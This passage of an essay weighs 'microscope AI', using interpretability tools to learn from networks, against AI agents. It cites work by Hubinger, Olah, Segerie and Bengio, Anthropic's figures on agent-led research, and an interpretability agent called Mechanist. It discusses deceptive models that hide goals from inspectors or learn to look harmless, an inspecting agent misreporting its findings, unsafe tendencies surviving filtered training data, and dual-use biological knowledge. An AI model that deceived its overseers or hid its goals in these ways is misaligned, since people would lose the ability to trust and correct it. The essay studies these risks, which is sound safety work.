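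What the network predicts probably matters more. Hubinger's overview also describes "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Without a detailed model of people, it should be worse at deceiving them. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. This suggests that a network trained on DNA or photographs of retinas is a much safer microscope than one trained on everything people have written, which has to predict what people with all kinds of goals will say. Most of the networks that scientists have inspected so far are narrow predictors, like those trained on DNA or retinas. But few people worried that a model of the retina would pursue goals, so its safety is weak evidence that microscopes could safely replace general-purpose agents.

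### Finding a goal before it does harm

The strict recipe relies on checking that the network is not optimizing, but some questions, such as which action is best for somebody, may require it to search. Hubinger says people could exclude such questions, make sure that the network estimates the answers without searching, or make the search safe in some other way.

People need not lose much by excluding the questions if they do the searching themselves. A doctor who wants the best of a thousand drugs could read from the model what each one does, then compare the effects. Nothing inside the model would have to rank the drugs. Byrnes hoped for tools that would search a model's causal knowledge for ways to reach a desired result. Such a tool would be convenient, and people could examine how it searched, but the tool and the model together would be a planner, and would become an agent once someone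 let them carry out their plans.

The check may also come too late, because a network might start to optimize, and learn to hide it, before anyone's tools are good enough to detect it. In discussing a different proposal, Hubinger thought it unlikely that people would catch a deceptive model by inspecting it after training, because their tools would have to work on a model that was trying to fool them. He suggested building the checks into training to prevent deception from developing. But a network penalised for what its inspectors see may learn to look harmless, a risk that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also mentions.

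How much inspection reduces the risk depends on how reliably the tools detect hidden mesa-optimizers. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a hidden mesa-optimizer, and that inspection catches nine in ten of these with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs, 910 pass, and 10 of those contain a mesa-optimizer, or about 1%. If the mesa-optimizers are good at hiding and inspection catches only one in ten, 990 runs pass and 90 of them contain one, or about 9%. That is barely below the 10% rate without inspection, but researchers could not tell from a clean report which situation they were in.

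Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that auditing models for deception was out of reach for interpretability, and that preventing deception looked more workable. Researchers have since had some success, for example with the text descriptions that revealed when a Claude model believed it was being tested. But finding some hidden beliefs is much easier than showing that a network has no hidden goals, so Segerie still seems right about the strict recipe. The objection matters much less when microscopes are used for science, because overlooking a feature there usually just means missing a discovery.

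### Knowledge in the wrong hands

Even a harmless network can contain dangerous knowledge. A microscope that revealed why some viruses spread easily would help both vaccine designers and people who wanted to start a pandemic. Agents carry a similar risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic warned that AI that designs biological molecules by itself could help someone build a bioweapon as well as speed up medicine. The company blocks protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on its model Claude Fable 5, and is building a system of vetted access.

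Microscope AI is worse than a deployed model in one respect, because a company can refuse requests to a model that it runs on its own computers but can't withdraw a principle once people have understood and published it. The most valuable kind of finding, a short rule that anyone can apply without the network, is also the easiest to misuse. Laboratories could restrict access to the model and decide what to publish, as they already do with some research on viruses, but these precautions depend on people rather than on the absence of an agent.

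Hubinger raises a related concern that STEM AI could produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, without helping anyone understand how to make that AI safe. Microscope AI applied to physics or chemistry could have the same effect. Using it to learn how neural networks work would help with safety, but might also speed up AI progress.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress, but he is willing to bet that its benefits outweigh the harm from that. He thinks the main question is whether engineers who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error can. If they can, progress speeds up, but the field also moves towards systems that people understand, which should be easier to align with human wishes. If they can't, interpretability brings neither the faster progress nor this benefit.

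The two effects may not be so closely linked. A company could take a useful trick from interpretability research, use it in an automated search for better designs, and end up with a stronger model that nobody understands. Segerie was less optimistic than Olah and worried that interpretability could be harmful overall, partly because it might give people a false sense of control.

### Scientist AI

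Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative to agents, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Like a microscope, it is meant to explain the world without acting in it, but it is closer to an oracle because it delivers its knowledge as answers.

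Both parts of the system are supposed to keep track of how uncertain they are. Instead of trusting the best theory, the system averages over all the plausible ones:

P(answer) = P(answer | theory 1) × P(theory 1) + P(answer | theory 2) × P(theory 2) + …

Suppose the data make one theory of a drug 70% likely and another 30% likely. The chance of serious harm is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second. The system should report a 12.7% chance of serious harm (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%). A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%, and a doctor might then give the drug to thousands of people.

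Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Microscope AI can't do this, because an agent may take many actions in the time a person needs to interpret one feature.

Scientist AI is faster to use, but its users have to trust that training made its answers honest, while people who read a network's internals have to trust their tools and their own interpretation. Readable theories would help, but readers still couldn't tell whether the network had left out a better theory. Christiano's argument about hostile predictors also applies to any system that aims at ideal prediction, whether people use its answers or its internals. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using interpretability tools to check whether the network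 behind the answers works as intended.

### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safe method does little good if everyone chooses a more dangerous one. Hubinger's overview notes that doing nothing is also a safe proposal, but it doesn't change what other people will build. The overview divides competitiveness into two questions. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

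In 2020, Hubinger thought that training the predictors would be competitive, citing the success of the language model GPT-2. That was a good guess, since companies still begin training their leading language models by having them predict text. It was less certain how much work it would take to extract what the predictors have learned. If a team is a year ahead of its rivals but needs two years to interpret its model, it loses the lead even if the interpretation is excellent.

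Hubinger thought performance competitiveness was perhaps the biggest open question. He expected microscopes to be little use for jobs that need fine motor control, or for large numbers of small decisions that are each worth too little to justify paying a person. At most, they might teach people how to build other systems for these jobs safely. He thought they had "a real shot" at work that involves a few important decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research, because keeping a person involved would cost little. People might even pay extra for a human decision-maker who is easier to negotiate with.

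Anthropic's monitoring figures illustrate the scale of the work that microscope AI can't do. If people spent only ten seconds on each of a billion agent decisions, it would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for more than 17,000 people. A better understanding of the world would not reduce that time much.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a broader case that agents will outcompete AIs used only as tools. It argues that agents are faster and cheaper than systems that wait for a person to approve every step, and that they should also be better at learning and reasoning because they can choose what to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

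A toy example shows how large this second advantage can be. Suppose a chemical is toxic above some dose between 0 and 1,000 units, and each test reveals only whether one dose is toxic. An agent that chooses the doses can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough to locate the threshold to within about one unit, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A network that learns from records of tests at random doses would need about 2,000 records to do equally well on average. An agent that runs experiments can also find out what causes what, which a network often can't learn from records alone. Scientists using microscope AI can run their own experiments, as Avsec and colleagues did with edited DNA, but the research then moves only as fast as people can work.

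Olah mostly agreed with Gwern and thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. But he objected to treating agents as inevitable. He said they were the default path mainly because many people saw them as the shortest path, and that much better tools or a change in AI researchers' priorities might make another path possible. Hubinger added that if the largest group of AI developers had a strong lead, it might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time.

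### What developers chose by 2026

Hubinger thought microscopes might be good enough for some jobs, including AI research. By 2026, companies were giving agents a growing share of that research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

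The estimate depends heavily on Claude's judgement. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. A grader that overrated its own model's contribution would inflate the 26%. Such a bias would less easily explain a rise from under 1% in six months, unless the grading had also changed.

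Agents are fast and widely used, but they still need people to judge their work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce published research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly saturated it fifteen months later. In a laboratory task that The Next Web describes, Claude produced a report within 25 minutes, while the human laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. But when Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading Claude and GPT models, on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

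Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly by having one team use microscope AI and another use an agent on the same problem. The choices of AI companies are still strong evidence about training competitiveness, because the pressure to remove people grows as everything else gets faster. For example, a research project might take 100 days, 20 of which people spend understanding the results. If agents make the other 80 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, and the share spent on human understanding rises from a fifth to most of the project. A rival that lets agents speed up the interpretation by the same factor finishes in 10 days.

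This pressure exists only while rivals are racing. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. Coordination would give microscope AI more time, much as a strong lead would in Hubinger's account, but it would not make microscope AI better at jobs that consist of a billion small decisions.

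### When an agent operates the microscope

The obvious way to speed up the inspection of models is to have an agent do it. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with four agents. One proposes hypotheses about what happens inside a network, another designs and runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. They can use 32 interpretability methods and a map of 13,000 earlier studies.

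To check how reliable Mechanist is, Wang and colleagues gave it the central claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design and run its own experiments to test them. Three human experts gave it 83% for experimental design and 92% for carrying out the experiments. It scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on all four measures. It scored only 67% on the papers about AI safety, but the 16 papers covered nine topics, so a different selection could easily change the score for any one topic.

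In one case study, Mechanist searched existing descriptions of features in the DNA model Evo 2 and found one associated with alpha helices, a common spiral structure in proteins. When it strengthened this feature, Evo 2 generated DNA for proteins with a helix content of 56.6%, up from 43.8%, according to another model's predictions of their shapes. Strengthening a random feature made almost no difference. This was a way to control Evo 2's output rather than microscope AI, because nobody learned anything new about helices. The same agents could presumably look for unknown biology, but they would have no existing description to search for.

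Mechanist's users set the goal and the criteria for success, and agents do the rest, so its safety can't come from avoiding the use of agents.

| Arrangement | What people receive | Who or what acts | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope read by people | Readings of a network's internals | People | Their tools and their own interpretation |
| Scientist AI | Theories and probabilities | People | The honesty of the answers |
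| Microscope operated by an agent | A report on a network's internals | The agent, then people | The agent, except where they can check its report |
| Ordinary agent | The results of its actions | The agent | The agent and those who monitor it |

The network being inspected still takes no actions, but the agent inspecting it writes and runs code and chooses what to tell people. The agent could misreport a finding or misuse the computer it works on. If people also rely on the agent to check the network for hidden goals, they need to know that the agent has none itself. Wang and colleagues recommend using Mechanist as a partner to human scientists, although it can run without them, because human involvement makes its findings more reliable.

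Some of the safety case still holds if people design the arrangement carefully. An agent that inspects a network needs the network, some data and a computer, but no bank account, laboratory or open internet connection, so its users can restrict it much more tightly than an agent that runs a business. They can also require it to report findings that others can test without the network, and withhold the final test data from it. A false claim that short DNA fragments indicate a disease should then fail in new patients, whether the agent made a mistake or lied. However, testing the reported patterns would not reveal any that the agent left out.

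A further danger is that an agent's bad tendencies may spread to later models trained on its reports, even if developers check that every report looks harmless. In one of Mechanist's own experiments, the agents trained a model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers, and kept only those that a filter judged safe. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers. The copy gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% for the original model and 18.3% for a copy trained on safe answers from an ordinary model.

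### Models that people can read from the start

An agent may also make microscope AI unnecessary by writing a readable theory directly. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) discuss how AI is starting to change the way scientists constrain, build and interpret their models. Here, a scientific model is a set of equations whose terms stand for real things, such as the infection rate in the epidemic model described earlier. Constraining the model means finding which values fit the measurements, and building it includes deciding which terms it needs.

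If an AI system proposes such equations and tests them on data, scientists can read them without a sparse autoencoder or a probe. The equations are the model, so nobody has to check whether an interpretation is faithful to a network. This removes the most demanding step of microscope AI and makes AI-written models a serious competitor to it for learning about the world. The evidence still needs the same care, because different equations can fit the same data, and an AI that tries thousands of them is bound to find some that fit by chance.

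The approach works best when a short theory captures most of the pattern. Such a theory probably exists for orbits and for choices between two products, but perhaps not for the differences between men's and women's retinas, which experts have struggled for years to put into words. Even without such a theory, a network can help, because its accuracy shows how much a readable theory leaves unexplained. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to find which of a simple rule's mistakes were worth correcting.

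People also have to decide what is worth explaining. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that Schwartz, a physicist, built with Claude. Similar calculations occur in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, the connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts who could steer the project towards questions that mattered in their fields. They could do this because they understood those fields, which is a reason to keep investing in human understanding even when agents do most of the calculations.

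In some work, people want understanding itself. A hospital that needs a diagnosis can use a network's output, and a company that needs working software can use an agent. But a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, a chess player who has to find the next move without a computer, and a court that has to give reasons for a decision must understand for themselves. An agent that finishes the task sooner without improving their understanding is not a substitute, so Hubinger's test of performance competitiveness has a different result in these cases.

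Even here, microscopes have to compete with AI systems that explain things in words. Getting a clear written explanation takes less work than months of interpretability research, and people can often check the explanation by applying it to new cases. Microscopes are most likely to be competitive where no AI system can give an explanation. For example, a network that detects a pattern in photographs of the retina can't describe it, and neither can a chatbot trained on every ophthalmology textbook if no ophthalmologist has ever noticed the pattern. Somebody has to look inside the network, or use it to generate examples, to identify the pattern and describe it. An agent could do much of that work, but ophthalmologists who want to recognise the pattern themselves would still have to learn to see it.
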